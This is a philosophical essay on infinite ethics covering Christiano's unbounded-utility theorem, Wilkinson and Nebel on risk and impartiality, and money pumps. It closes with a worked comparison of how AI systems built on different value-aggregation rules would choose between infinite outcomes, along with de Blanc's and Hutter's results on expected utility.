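Ordinary acts would raise the same problem if human generations never ended. In Wilkinson's earlier example, someone can save several lives by finishing a paper. The people she saves might have infinitely many descendants who wouldn't otherwise exist, while infinitely many other people might exist only if she doesn't finish. If we compare outcomes person by person, there are then infinite gains and infinite losses. If we instead compare whoever lives at each place or time, her choice might not change the expected wellbeing at any later position, and only the lives she saves would count. So whether her options can be ranked depends partly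 on whether we compare people or positions, and partly on whether the generations really go on forever.

Tarsney and Wilkinson suspect that the hard cases arise mainly in important choices. What we eat for breakfast may not affect humanity's chances of long-term survival at all, but efforts to prevent extinction are meant to. These choices matter most to longtermists, who think the value of our acts depends mainly on the far future. If the infinite effects can be compared, they strengthen the case for longtermism, since they outweigh any finite effect. If they can't, an additive theory may give no guidance on the most important decisions. Tarsney and Wilkinson hope that incomparability is less widespread than this, but they admit that nobody has yet found a theory that shows it.

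### Deciding for infinitely many copies

Carlsmith's other route to infinite influence requires no new physics. Suppose you can either donate $5,000 and save a life or spend it on a family holiday. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many people very much like you face very similar choices. You can't cause them to do anything, but your donating would be strong evidence that they donate too. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you should expect the world to be like if you do it, whether or not you cause the result. By that standard, you are choosing between infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many family holidays.

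The people the donors save are better off, and the families who stay at home are worse off. Both groups are infinite, so the sum of differences is undefined. A life is worth far more than a holiday, but the example with four groups showed that larger gains per person don't make such a sum defined.

Even the choice between saving five people and saving one becomes a problem. If infinitely many rescuers choose as you do and you save the five, infinitely many people survive and infinitely many others die. The sum of differences answered Bostrom because it let us ignore the rest of the universe, but someone who accepts Carlsmith's reasoning can no longer ignore it.

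Some shared choices are still easy. If you can help a stranger without making anyone worse off, infinitely many people gain and none lose, so helping is better by the Pareto principle. The same is true when the person who suffers also gets a larger benefit, as when you see a dentist. Only choices that benefit some people and harm others become unrankable.

The argument that the universe improves everywhere because each rescuer saves four more lives than they lose depends on grouping each set of five with the one person who dies nearby. Carlsmith suggests that a ranking based on growing regions might give this result and leave us to do whatever is best locally. But because infinitely many people live and infinitely many die, we could also divide the same people into groups in which one person lives and five die. To prefer the first grouping, we have to care about who is near whom, and then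 people are no longer interchangeable.

How serious this problem is depends on which decision theory is right. If only the effects we cause are relevant, what our copies do makes no difference to our choice. Carlsmith's best guess is some decision theory that counts correlated choices. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention the problem in a note and add that a small credence in such a theory might be enough to make our choices slightly affect infinitely many people's prospects. I don't think this possibility is as remote as baby universes, but it is controversial, and people mostly ignore it in everyday moral reasoning.

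### Every history

Knutzen denies that our choices can make an infinite universe better or worse. If space is infinite and contains matter throughout, starting conditions vary at random from region to region, so everything with a probability above zero happens somewhere. Every physically possible history of finite length therefore occurs, including histories that match ours until somebody chooses differently. Knutzen argues that nothing we do affects which histories occur.

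In his example, you can help a woman named Ayumi with very little sacrifice. Suppose that your duplicates help hers two thirds of the time. Physical laws determine this ratio, and helping Ayumi doesn't change it. Your help makes her better off but doesn't change the moral quality of the world as a whole. Your choice only determines whether you are in a history where you help her or one where you don't.

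Knutzen thinks it is far more likely that an argument that helping people is pointless contains a mistake than that our reasons to help are illusory. So he says that any duty to promote value must apply only "around here", which could mean the whole region we can affect. If he is right, no decision requires ranking infinite worlds, because no decision makes one better or worse.

But his argument depends on what counts as a change in quality. The actual world, where you help Ayumi, contains the same kinds of histories in the same proportions as a world that differs only in that you don't help her. Yet Ayumi is better off in the actual world and nobody is worse off, so the actual world is better by Pareto. Denying this requires holding that only the overall pattern of lives counts, not who has which life, as Anonymity implies.

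Knutzen expects this reply and asks why, even if Pareto gives us a reason to help Ayumi, the result should matter from a point of view that attaches no special importance to where we are. A defender of Pareto can answer that it matters for Ayumi's sake. Her duplicates' good fortune doesn't benefit her, and we can say so without treating our part of the universe as special.

The claim that we can't affect the ratio also assumes that only a decision's causal effects matter. Nobody knows what share of their duplicates help people in Ayumi's position. Someone who uses evidential decision theory would treat her own decision to help as evidence that the share is higher.

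Knutzen is more convincing when he describes reasons that don't involve improving the world. He borrows an example from Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin about a father who runs to comfort his crying daughter. The father wouldn't hesitate if he learned that other versions of them existed elsewhere, some of whom behaved differently. Knutzen thinks respect for persons works similarly, because we owe people decent treatment whatever happens in distant regions. Someone who acts for such reasons can make many decisions without any view about infinite worlds. But respect for persons doesn't by itself settle which of two infinite populations to create.

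### Choices that nobody may ever face

In comments under Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics*, Manheim said that people were already putting too much effort into a subject with little bearing on actual decisions. He wrote that even if physicists are right that the universe is infinite, their theories strongly suggest that we can affect only a finite part of it. He was also frustrated that the essay didn't address his paper with Sandberg.

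Carlsmith replied that the essay did discuss this limit. He argued that infinite effects could still matter in practice if current physics is wrong about what we can influence, or if our choices are correlated with infinitely many others. They would matter to ethical theory even if they never affected a decision, because ethical theories usually aim to cover physically impossible cases too.

On the first point, Manheim answered that a possibility can get our attention because it is plausible or because it is interesting, so people with limited time should demand more evidence for especially interesting ones. He added that most past changes in physics had tightened the limits on what can happen. This is a good reason not to spend much time on baby universes, but it doesn't address correlated choices, which would matter even if physics never changed.

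Carlsmith also argues that ethics should be able to judge infinite cases even if we never face one. If God were deciding whether to create an infinite heaven or an infinite hell, we would want the heaven. That judgement is evidence about what we value, and we could look for principles that explain it and similar judgements.

Bostrom distinguishes several standards for judging a theory by cases of this kind. Under the strictest standard, we should reject a theory if it gives sufficiently implausible advice about any possible case, however far-fetched. A more lenient standard requires sensible advice only in cases that are at least somewhat realistic, and the laxest requires only that a theory normally avoid perverse advice in the cases we are most likely to meet. Adding up total value fails all of them, because we may well be living in a canonically infinite world. Ranking worlds by the sum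 of differences passes the laxest standard, at least if only the effects we cause are relevant.

The principle also correctly ranks heaven above hell, even if they would contain different people, because Tarsney and Wilkinson's version counts not existing as a utility of 0. Everyone in heaven then gains by existing, everyone who would have been in hell gains by not existing, and no one loses. It needs no order or weights to reach this verdict, but it still leaves many other pairs of worlds incomparable.

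Some of Carlsmith's cases are harder to judge without deciding what we are comparing. One case has two worlds. In the first, infinitely many people live in heaven but each has to put up with a speck of dust. In the second, infinitely many people are in hell but each gets a lollipop. If we count only moments of pleasure and pain, both worlds contain infinitely many of each, and we could rearrange the moments to make either world look better. If we compare whole lives, heaven with the specks is plainly better. We can therefore learn something about the form of our values from a clear verdict, in this case that lives matter as well as moments.

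Manheim objected to drawing general rules from such verdicts. He compared it to training a classifier on a few small, black, furry cats. The classifier might learn to exclude large grey cats and include small black dogs, and we might then keep patching the rule instead of looking at each animal. In his view, people similarly find a moral theory plausible in familiar cases, apply it far outside them, and come to regard its verdicts as obvious. This objection casts doubt on the assumption that, because we can judge heaven better than hell, there must be some ranking of Alternating and Thinning that we have yet to discover. It doesn't cast doubt on the judgement about heaven and hell itself, which hardly depends on a theory.

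## What changes when the agent is unsure which world it is in?

Someone who thinks our universe is almost certainly finite still has to allow for the chance that it isn't. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected value, which we find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose we give one chance in a trillion to a world with infinitely many good lives, and count its value as infinite. A trillionth of infinity is still infinite, so donating a fortune to a hospital and burning it have the same expected value, unless one of them rules out the infinite world. If we also allow a tiny chance of a world with infinitely many bad lives, we have to add infinity to minus infinity, and the expected value of every option is undefined.

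Lowering the probability of an infinite universe makes no difference until it reaches zero. But if someone gives it a probability of exactly zero, no evidence could change her mind, because the ordinary rules for updating never raise a probability from zero.

### Putting infinity first

We could give infinite stakes priority by choosing whatever gives the best chance of an infinitely good outcome and using finite values only to break ties. One reason to accept this view is that if it is always better to save more people, saving infinitely many is better than saving any finite number.

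But the rule doesn't tell us enough. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of raising everyone in an infinite population from 0 to 2, and another has an 11% chance of raising them all from 0 to 1. The rule favours the second project because it has the higher chance of an infinite gain. Yet each person's expected gain is 0.2 under the first and only 0.11 under the second. To explain why the first is better, we have to say how much better one infinite world is than another. We also have to say how to weigh infinite goods against infinite evils if a project makes both an infinite heaven and an infinite hell slightly more likely. *On infinite ethics* likewise argues that being "fanatical" about infinities doesn't help much, because the hard part is valuing different infinite outcomes and lotteries over them.

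### A contradiction without infinite worlds

An agent certain that the world is finite would avoid these problems, but she might still face a similar one. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proved that three principles about lotteries contradict each other even if every possible outcome is finite. His argument resembles an earlier one by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

The first principle, Antisymmetry, is that two lotteries can't each be better than the other, so no lottery is better than itself. The second, Unbounded Utilities, is that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that a 50% chance of the next outcome and a 50% chance of the starting point is always better than the current outcome for certain. The third, Dominance, is that replacing every prize in a lottery with something better, while keeping the probabilities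 the same, improves the lottery.

Suppose we could save 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 people and so on. Most people who care about how many are saved would prefer a 50% chance of saving three people to saving one for certain, and a 50% chance of saving nine to saving three for certain. If they keep preferring the gamble however large the numbers get, they satisfy the second principle. Now consider a version of the St. Petersburg lottery, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a game whose prizes grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink.

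| Chance | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | save 0 | 50% chance of saving 1, otherwise 0 |
| 1/4 | save 1 | 50% chance of saving 3, otherwise 0 |
| 1/8 | save 3 | 50% chance of saving 9, otherwise 0 |
| 1/16 | save 9 | 50% chance of saving 27, otherwise 0 |
| … | … | … |

Each replacement is better than the original prize, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But in the new lottery, the chance of saving nobody is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which comes to 1/2. The chance of saving one person is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of saving three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on down the table. These are the original chances, so the new lottery is the same as the old one. It would then be better than itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

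The proof doesn't assume that preferences are complete or even transitive. An agent who leaves some lotteries unranked can therefore avoid its conclusion only if she also fails to rank lotteries that Dominance requires her to rank.

Christiano also has a version for people who think that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of saving one person, a 1/4 chance of losing three, a 1/8 chance of saving nine, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is bad on balance. The first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4, or −1/4. If we instead set the first outcome aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome is good and so is every pair. The second and third together contribute −3/4 + 9/8, or 3/8. So the lottery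 is both a mixture of bad gambles and a mixture of good ones. This version needs only a weaker form of Dominance, which says that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse.

These results matter for infinite populations because a person can have unbounded utilities without having any view about infinite worlds. If each extra happy person adds the same amount of value, value already has no upper limit across finite worlds. The lottery is also less artificial than it looks, because we are unsure how many people will ever live, and for any number we name, a larger one seems possible. Christiano thinks his own beliefs about the universe give an infinite expected number of happy people. He says he gave up on unbounded utilities less because of the theorems than because he tried to work out the value of speeding up technological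 progress and couldn't get a coherent answer.

He considers several ways to avoid the contradiction and dislikes most of them. If we call all infinitely good lotteries incomparable, we have no reason to want an extra dollar in every possible world, or to double the chance of every good one. Ignoring tiny probabilities violates Dominance even for finite lotteries, because mixing two lotteries can push a chance below the threshold and reverse a preference. Extended number systems such as Ord's hyperreals don't remove the contradiction, since the proof doesn't use numerical utilities. He thinks someone determined to keep unbounded utilities should consider representing uncertainty with something other than probability. He later became more sympathetic to rejecting Dominance, though he still found it jarring.

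### Which lotteries should count?

The proof assumes that we have preferences over every lottery we can write down, including ones with infinitely many possible prizes. We could keep unbounded utilities and deny this. A lottery with unboundedly large prizes can still have a finite expectation if the probabilities shrink fast enough. For example, if each probability is a quarter of the one before, instead of half, the terms in the expected number of people saved shrink by a quarter each time, so their sum is finite. Mixing any finite number of such lotteries gives another lottery with a finite expectation. This is all that expected utility theory requires, because its axioms concern finite mixtures. Dominance, as Christiano states it, also applies to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries.

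This reply is mathematically sound, but it requires our beliefs to give very good and very bad outcomes low enough probabilities, whatever we learn. The universal distribution, which favours worlds with short descriptions, doesn't do this. A short program can pick a target utility using St. Petersburg odds and then search through possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. The distribution gives this program some positive probability, so the expected utility is infinite or undefined for any unbounded computable utility function.

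An agent could add a penalty that lowers the probability of a hypothesis the more people it lets her affect. Christiano objects that this penalty addresses only the chance that her own decision is pivotal. If one universe could contain a vast number of people whose fate depends on her, another could contain a vast number of people eating sandwiches and making ordinary decisions like hers. The stakes would be enormous there too, even though nobody has unusual influence.

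We could instead allow only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. But Christiano points out that this restriction is hard to maintain if we might face infinitely many decisions. His parents' choices about how to raise him affected what he would choose in each one, so their choices seem to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

Allowing the St. Petersburg lottery also creates a practical problem. Suppose someone holds a ticket for it and learns what she has won. Whatever the prize, it is finite, so she would rather have a new ticket, or even a 50% chance of one. Somebody could charge her for the exchange each time she learned her prize. Nobody can actually sell such tickets, because nobody can promise to pay prizes of every size, so she would not lose money this way, but her preferences would still be inconsistent.

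### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility limits how good or bad any outcome can be, so every lottery has a finite expected utility and Christiano's series of outcomes eventually ends. A high enough limit need not make much difference in everyday life. Christiano thinks an agent with a very high but finite limit would mostly act sensibly, by learning about its situation and keeping its options open.

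Bounded utility causes trouble near its upper bound. Suppose the utility of a world with *n* good lives is *n* divided by *n* plus ten billion. Ten billion lives have a utility of 0.5, a trillion have about 0.99, and the limit is 1. This agent would choose a trillion good lives for certain over a 98% chance of a quadrillion and a 2% chance of none, because the gamble's expected utility is just under 0.98. Yet the gamble has 980 times as many good lives on average. We could raise the bound, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

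Some people would accept this as ordinary caution. Others insist that their concern for people doesn't fade as the numbers grow. The theorem shows that this concern conflicts with the other principles, but not that they are wrong about what they care about. We may have good reason to distrust someone who claims to have unbounded utilities but has never tried to make decisions with them. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if people began to matter less at exactly the point that makes the mathematics convenient.

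A ceiling on the total also doesn't help when the population is infinite. If infinitely many people already have good lives and nobody has a bad one, the formula gives the world a utility of 1. It gives the same utility if a billion of those lives never begin, so acts that affect only finitely many people again have no value. Weights with a finite sum, like those used in discounting, would make every improvement count, but the weights can't all be equal.

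### Better for everybody, worse for certain

In work on risk, by contrast, Wilkinson starts with infinite worlds that we can already compare, and asks how to compare lotteries over them. Frank Arntzenius, Bostrom and Christopher Meacham suggest, in different forms, working out each person's expected utility under each option and then comparing these as if they were the utilities in two worlds. For example, if a fair coin gives everyone either 2 or 0, everyone has an expected utility of 1. By Pareto, the coin toss is then better than the certainty of a world with utilities 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

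Wilkinson rejects this approach because of a case he calls Egregious Energy. A new fuel will benefit some people for a while, but its pollution will harm everyone who comes afterwards, forever, though by less and less. The longer the fuel takes to start working, the more people it will eventually benefit. In the table, 0 is how well off people would be without the fuel.

| Chance | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
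|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected utility | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

Everyone's expected utility is above 0, so everyone's prospects are better with the fuel. But in every row, the benefits are finite and the harms are infinite, because each later group loses 1 in total. So using the fuel is certain to make the world worse.

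Wilkinson thinks we should refuse the fuel. His principle of Guaranteed Betterness says that if every possible result of one option is better than every possible result of another, the first option is better. He argues that a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, which he thinks is a better world rather than better prospects for any particular person.

He also argues that the person-by-person method can give the opposite answer when nothing of value has changed. In the first row, one of the first seven people has 2, two lose 1/2 each and four lose 1/4 each, for a total of 0. A world where all seven have 0 and everyone else fares as before is therefore equally good. After similar replacements in the other rows, each possible world is as good as the one it replaced, but nobody has a positive expected utility, so the method now implies that the agent should reject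 the fuel.

This argument is convincing if lotteries get their value from the worlds they might lead to. Someone who cares about each person separately may disagree, and could ask for whose sake we are refusing the fuel when each person would have reason to want it beforehand. Tarsney and Wilkinson's later method does not favor either option here, because the probability-weighted gains and losses are both infinite and their sum depends on the order of addition.

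Wilkinson's own proposal is to pick one world as a baseline, add up how much each other world differs from it, and only then take expectations. Suppose a coin toss gives people utilities of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, … on heads and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … on tails, and the alternative is that everyone has 1. If the tails world is the baseline, heads is better by 5 and the alternative by 2. The coin toss is better than the alternative because its expected difference is 2½. (Wilkinson's text mistakenly gives 4½.) In Egregious Energy, every possible result of using the fuel is infinitely worse than the baseline, so his method rules out using it.

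He extends the method to some cases where the differences are infinite by estimating their relative size. For example, one option gives people 1, 0, 1, 0, … for certain, and the other is a gamble with a 50% chance that everyone has 3 and a 50% chance that everyone has 0. Compared with the certain option, winning the gamble gives people 2, 3, 2, 3, … more, and losing it gives them 1, 0, 1, 0, … less. Each person's gain is at least twice their loss, and winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble is better.

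But the method can easily fail to rank a gamble. If the gamble's prize is that everyone has 2, winning adds 1, 2, 1, 2, …, which is at least as large as the loss for everyone. At even odds, the gamble is at least as good. If the chance of winning is even slightly below 50%, the gain has to be slightly larger than the loss to compensate, and for the odd-numbered people it isn't, so the method can't rank the gamble. Wilkinson answers that the rival method can't rank it either, and that a ranking that uses people's positions could decide the case. But such a ranking isn't available if people are interchangeable.

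### Caring about some people more than others

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive the ethics of distribution from what is good for each individual, including under risk. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (Nebel 2026) applies this approach to infinitely many people and concludes that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of them, we must care about some more than others.

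An argument for this conclusion needs only a few comparisons. Suppose infinitely many people each have a utility of 0, and an agent can raise some of them to 1. She thinks raising person 1 is better than raising nobody. She also limits the risks she will take, so if the chance of raising everyone is small enough, she would rather raise person 1 for certain. Say a chance of one in a thousand is small enough, though any other figure above zero would do.

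If she cares about people equally, raising person 1 for certain is as good as raising any other single person for certain. It is therefore as good as raising one person drawn at random from the first thousand. In that draw, each of the thousand has a one in a thousand chance of going up to 1. Each would have the same chance if a single draw decided whether all thousand went up together. If all she wants is what is best for each person, she should find the two draws equally good, since each person's prospects are the same in both.

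Now suppose the single draw raises everyone instead of only the first thousand. This improves the prospects of infinitely many people and worsens nobody's, so the new draw is better. By transitivity, a one in a thousand chance of raising everyone is better than raising person 1 for certain, but she preferred to raise person 1.

Unequal concern removes the contradiction because no single exchange rate has to hold for everybody. If person 1 has half of all the weight, person 2 a quarter, person 3 an eighth and so on, raising person 1 for certain is worth as much as a 50% chance of raising everyone. Raising person 10 for certain is worth about as much as a one in a thousand chance of raising everyone.

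The agent could instead give up her limit on risk, and hold that any chance of helping infinitely many people, however small, is worth more than certain help for one. The sum of differences and Wilkinson's method both imply this, because they count the gain to everyone as infinite. This view denies continuity, the standard axiom that a small enough chance of something better doesn't outweigh a certain good. The main dispute seems to be whether a rational agent may deny continuity. People who would let one person die for a one in a trillion trillion chance of slightly improving infinitely many lives will not feel forced to favour some people over others.

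She could also deny that the two draws are equally good. An agent with a ceiling on total utility does this. Each additional person saved matters less to her, so she prefers saving one person for certain to a one in a thousand chance of saving a thousand. But then she isn't guided only by what is best for each person, because nobody's prospects differ between the draws. Leaving some lotteries unranked weakens the argument only if she refuses to make the comparisons it uses.

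Nebel concludes that, on the individualistic approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, meaning that what is best depends on whose point of view we take. This makes sense of the unequal weights, because it is much less bizarre for each of us to give more weight to people close to us, and so no longer share a common aim, than for everyone to have to care most about the same person. For the commenter on *Infinite ethics comparisons*, the result would cast doubt on the question itself, because a rational and benevolent agent of this kind could have preferences over infinite worlds, but the people in them would not be interchangeable to her.

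### Leaving lotteries unranked

An agent who is impartial and doesn't give infinity priority may leave many lotteries unranked. Askell was willing to give up completeness for worlds, but one objection is that nobody can. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Nebel and his co-authors argue in *The Case for Comparability* that comparative words never allow gaps, so if two things are each at least as good as themselves, one must be at least as good as the other. A companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, defends the claim that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences. If this is right, someone who accepts transitivity must reject Pareto or Permutation Invariance, since together they leave Alternating and Thinning incomparable. But the claim is hard to reconcile with people who have no preference between two options and still have none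 when one of them improves slightly.

The more familiar objection is that an agent with gaps in her preferences can trade her way to a loss. Let Alternating-plus be Alternating with person 4 raised from 0 to 1. It is better than Alternating by Pareto, but neither is comparable with Thinning. Suppose an agent is going to get Alternating-plus, and someone offers her Thinning instead. She has no preference between them, so nothing stops her from accepting. If she is then offered Alternating in exchange for Thinning, nothing stops her from accepting that either. She ends up with Alternating, which is worse by her own standards than what she had at the start, because person 4 is worse off and nobody is better off. If she was also willing to pay a small fee for each trade, she would lose money as well.

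This is called a money pump. An agent with complete and transitive preferences never makes both trades. If she considered Thinning at least as good as Alternating-plus, she would prefer Thinning to Alternating and refuse the second offer. The agent with gaps doesn't have to accept either offer, so the argument shows only that her preferences permit the loss.

She can rule it out by remembering which options she has turned down and never choosing anything worse than any of those options. When she accepts Thinning, she turns down Alternating-plus. Alternating is worse than Alternating-plus, so she refuses the second exchange and keeps Thinning. She doesn't have to decide which of Alternating and Thinning is better.

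The agent can use her history to decide between Thinning and Alternating without going against her preferences, since they permit either choice. This may still seem irrational, because an agent who had started with Thinning would be free to exchange it for Alternating, although she would be choosing between the same two worlds. A bigger practical weakness is that the agent needs an accurate record of her past. If she forgets that she once had Alternating-plus, she could suffer the loss again.

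Risk creates a difficulty that memory doesn't solve. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* is about what rationality requires when we choose between risky options whose outcomes are "on a par", meaning that we value both but neither is better and they aren't equal. Caspar Hare has a well-known puzzle of this kind, which we can restate with infinite worlds. Let Thinning-plus be Thinning with person 4 raised from 0 to 1. A fair coin decides what two boxes contain.

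| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Alternating | Thinning |
| Right | Thinning-plus | Alternating-plus |

The right-hand box seems better, because it offers the same odds of the same two worlds, except that person 4 is better off in both, and everyone else has the same prospects either way. But if the coin lands heads, the agent has no preference between Alternating and Thinning-plus, and if it lands tails, she has none between Thinning and Alternating-plus. So she knows that she won't prefer the contents of the right-hand box, however the coin lands. We can therefore argue that she should take the right-hand box, or that she may take either.

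Now suppose she sees how the coin lands before she chooses. Her preferences let her take Alternating on heads and Thinning on tails. If she would do this, she is in effect taking the left box, and person 4 never benefits. The rule about remembering doesn't prevent this, because she hasn't turned anything down before the coin lands. She could prevent it by deciding in advance to take whichever world has the plus and keeping to that plan. Whether she has any reason to do so depends on whether she cares about person 4's prospects before the toss or only about how the resulting worlds compare.

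## What if an AI system is built with the wrong form of value?

An agent with no preference between two boxes still has to take one. If the agent is an AI system, the people who built it will have determined how it chooses, perhaps without thinking about infinite worlds. The commenter on the forum post similarly warned against assuming a structure for value that could "come back to bite us if we were wrong about infinite ethics".

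### Filling in the argument

The commenter didn't spell this worry out, but we can reconstruct it as an argument with four steps.

| Step | Is it in the comment? |
|---|---|
| Designers have to choose a form for a system's values, such as a sum, an average or a bounded total. | No |
| The form determines how the system compares infinite worlds, whether or not anyone intended it to. | Only by implication |
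| We don't know the right way to compare infinite worlds. | The commenter says only that we might be wrong |
| A capable system would act on our mistake and do harm. | Yes, but without saying how |

The commenter advises designers not to choose a form of value, and so would probably reject the claim that they have to choose one. The claim is more plausible for designers who write down what a system should value, or who train it to maximise a score that they take to measure value. Just by using a score, designers assume that value is complete.

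The form of value alone may not determine how a system compares infinite worlds. "Maximise total utility" could mean the plain sum, the sum of differences or Ord's hyperreal total, which all agree when the population is finite. But a running program still has to choose an option. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity minus infinity gives "not a number", and any greater-than comparison with it is false. Suppose a program goes through its options and switches whenever it finds a higher value. If every value is infinite or "not a number", it never switches, so it takes whichever option came first in its list, a rule nobody would defend as a view about ethics.

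### One choice under five rules

Suppose infinitely many people have utilities of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and a system has two options. Option X raises 1,000 people from 0 to 1. Option Z raises everyone at 0 to 0.5.

| Rule | Now | After X | After Z | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain infinite sum | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | Has no reason to prefer either |
| Midpoint of the highest and lowest recurring levels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Chooses Z and gives X no value |
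| Long-run average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Chooses Z and gives X no value |
| Sum of differences from now | 0 | 1,000 | ∞ | Chooses Z, but prefers X to nothing |
| Weights that halve with each place, if X helps person 2 | 0.67 | At least 0.92 | 0.83 | Chooses X |
| The same weights, if X doesn't help person 2 | 0.67 | At most 0.75 | 0.83 | Chooses Z |

With the halving weights, person 1 counts for 1/2, person 2 for 1/4, person 3 for 1/8 and so on. The people at 0 have a combined weight of 1/3, so option Z adds 1/6. Person 2 alone has a weight of 1/4, which is more than 1/6, while everyone else at 0 has a combined weight of 1/12, which is less. So whether the system helps 1,000 people or infinitely many depends entirely on whether person 2 is among the 1,000.

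Most people would probably choose Z, which also ranks highest by the midpoint, the average and the sum of differences. But if Z isn't available, a system that follows the plain sum, the midpoint or the average has no reason to help the 1,000 people, or to avoid harming another 1,000.

Now suppose Z is available but has only a one in a trillion chance of working, while X is certain to work. The system gambles on Z under the midpoint and the average because they give X no value, and under the sum of differences because an infinite gain takes priority at any odds. Under the halving weights, it chooses X if at least one of the 1,000 is among the first 42 people, and otherwise gambles on Z.

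If the 1,000 people would otherwise die, many of us would consider the gamble a terrible mistake, but others would accept it. This disagreement supports the claim that we don't know the right way to compare infinite worlds, although we can rank some of them.

The example also suggests that the hardest mistakes to catch would be those that appear only when a system believes it can affect infinitely many people. If a system followed the plain sum and believed that the universe was infinite, it would be indifferent between nearly all its options, and its designers would notice at once. A system that followed the sum of differences could pass every test in which only finitely many people were affected, because that rule gives sensible answers in those cases. Its designers would learn how it treats infinite stakes only when it came to believe that its actions could affect infinitely many people.

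Even two rules that agree throughout the table can have different forms. Dubey and Laguzzi discuss a rule similar to the midpoint rule, from a 2011 paper by Dubey and Mitra. It uses the highest and lowest levels in the whole population, including levels that only one person has. One version takes the point halfway between them, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 in the example, just like the midpoint rule.

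But consider two futures, one with utilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, … and the other with 1/2, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, …. Both start at 1/2 and rise toward 1, so both have a value of 0.75. Once the first person has died and the system counts only those still to come, the values are about 0.83 and 0.88. The system could choose the first future because the two were tied, then later pay to switch to the second despite learning nothing new. The forum post's midpoint rule avoids this because one person's utility can't change which levels recur.

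### When expected utility has no value

A general-purpose agent must also handle uncertainty about how the world works. AIXI, an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, applies a version of the universal distribution to every environment a computer program could produce. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it to study what a very capable agent would do.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) uses a model of this kind to prove that unbounded utility can prevent expected utility from having a finite value. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a perception from its environment. It gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a computable function puts a lower limit on each of these probabilities. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. This utility is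 "computably unbounded" from above if, for any level of utility, a program can find a beginning of such a sequence that guarantees at least that much. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utility is computably unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof uses a well-known fast-growing sequence. Given a list of computer programs, *B*(*j*) is the largest number that any of the first *j* programs prints before it stops. *B* exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of *j*. For each number that a program prints, some environment fits everything the agent has seen so far and will then provide at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink faster than some computable function, but their utilities grow as fast as *B*. So for infinitely many environments,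 probability times utility is at least 1, and the sum of these products can't converge to a finite value.

The agent can't avoid this problem by learning more, because the proof still holds after any finite number of observations. Like Christiano's theorem, the result doesn't require infinitely many people.

A real program would consider only some of the possible environments, so it would always get a finite answer, but the answer could depend on where it stopped. Suppose a system numbers its hypotheses and gives hypothesis *n* a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Under odd-numbered hypotheses, action A saves 3ⁿ lives and action B saves none. Under even-numbered ones, B saves 3ⁿ lives and A saves none. With nine hypotheses, the expected number of lives saved is 68 for A and 44 for B. With ten, it is 68 for A and 102 for B. An eleventh would make A better again, so a programmer who stopped at ten to save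 computing time would in effect have chosen B.

De Blanc points out several limits of his theorem. He thinks its most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like assuming that people care only about how their families appear to them. Without this assumption the theorem doesn't apply, although a similar argument might. The theorem also may not apply to an agent that uses a smaller set of hypotheses. Utility functions that no computer can calculate can be unbounded and still have finite expectations, but nobody could program one exactly.

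He suggests that the simplest solution is a bounded utility function. In an earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he proved for a simpler model that a computable utility function has finite expected values if and only if it is bounded. Bounds also help in the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), where expected utility stabilizes if the programs' fitness has an upper limit and average utility is a bounded, continuous function of fitness. Without such limits, even a small chance of one catastrophic program can drive expected utility towards minus infinity.

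An agent may have no best plan even if its utility is bounded. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example. An agent can press a button once, at any time *t*, for a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. The reward is always below 1, but however long the agent waits, it would do better to wait one step longer. If it never presses the button, it gets nothing. When Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to other utility functions, they therefore require continuity, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility.

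This technical condition has drastic consequences for impartiality. Suppose an agent meets infinitely many people one after another, each with a utility of 0 or 1, and values the resulting world by a continuous function. In Alternating, where the utilities alternate between 0 and 1, we can swap finitely many people to make as many of its first utilities as we like match those of any other world. Under finite Anonymity the swaps leave its value unchanged, and by continuity two worlds that match for long enough have nearly the same value. So every world has the same value as Alternating, even one where everyone has 0.

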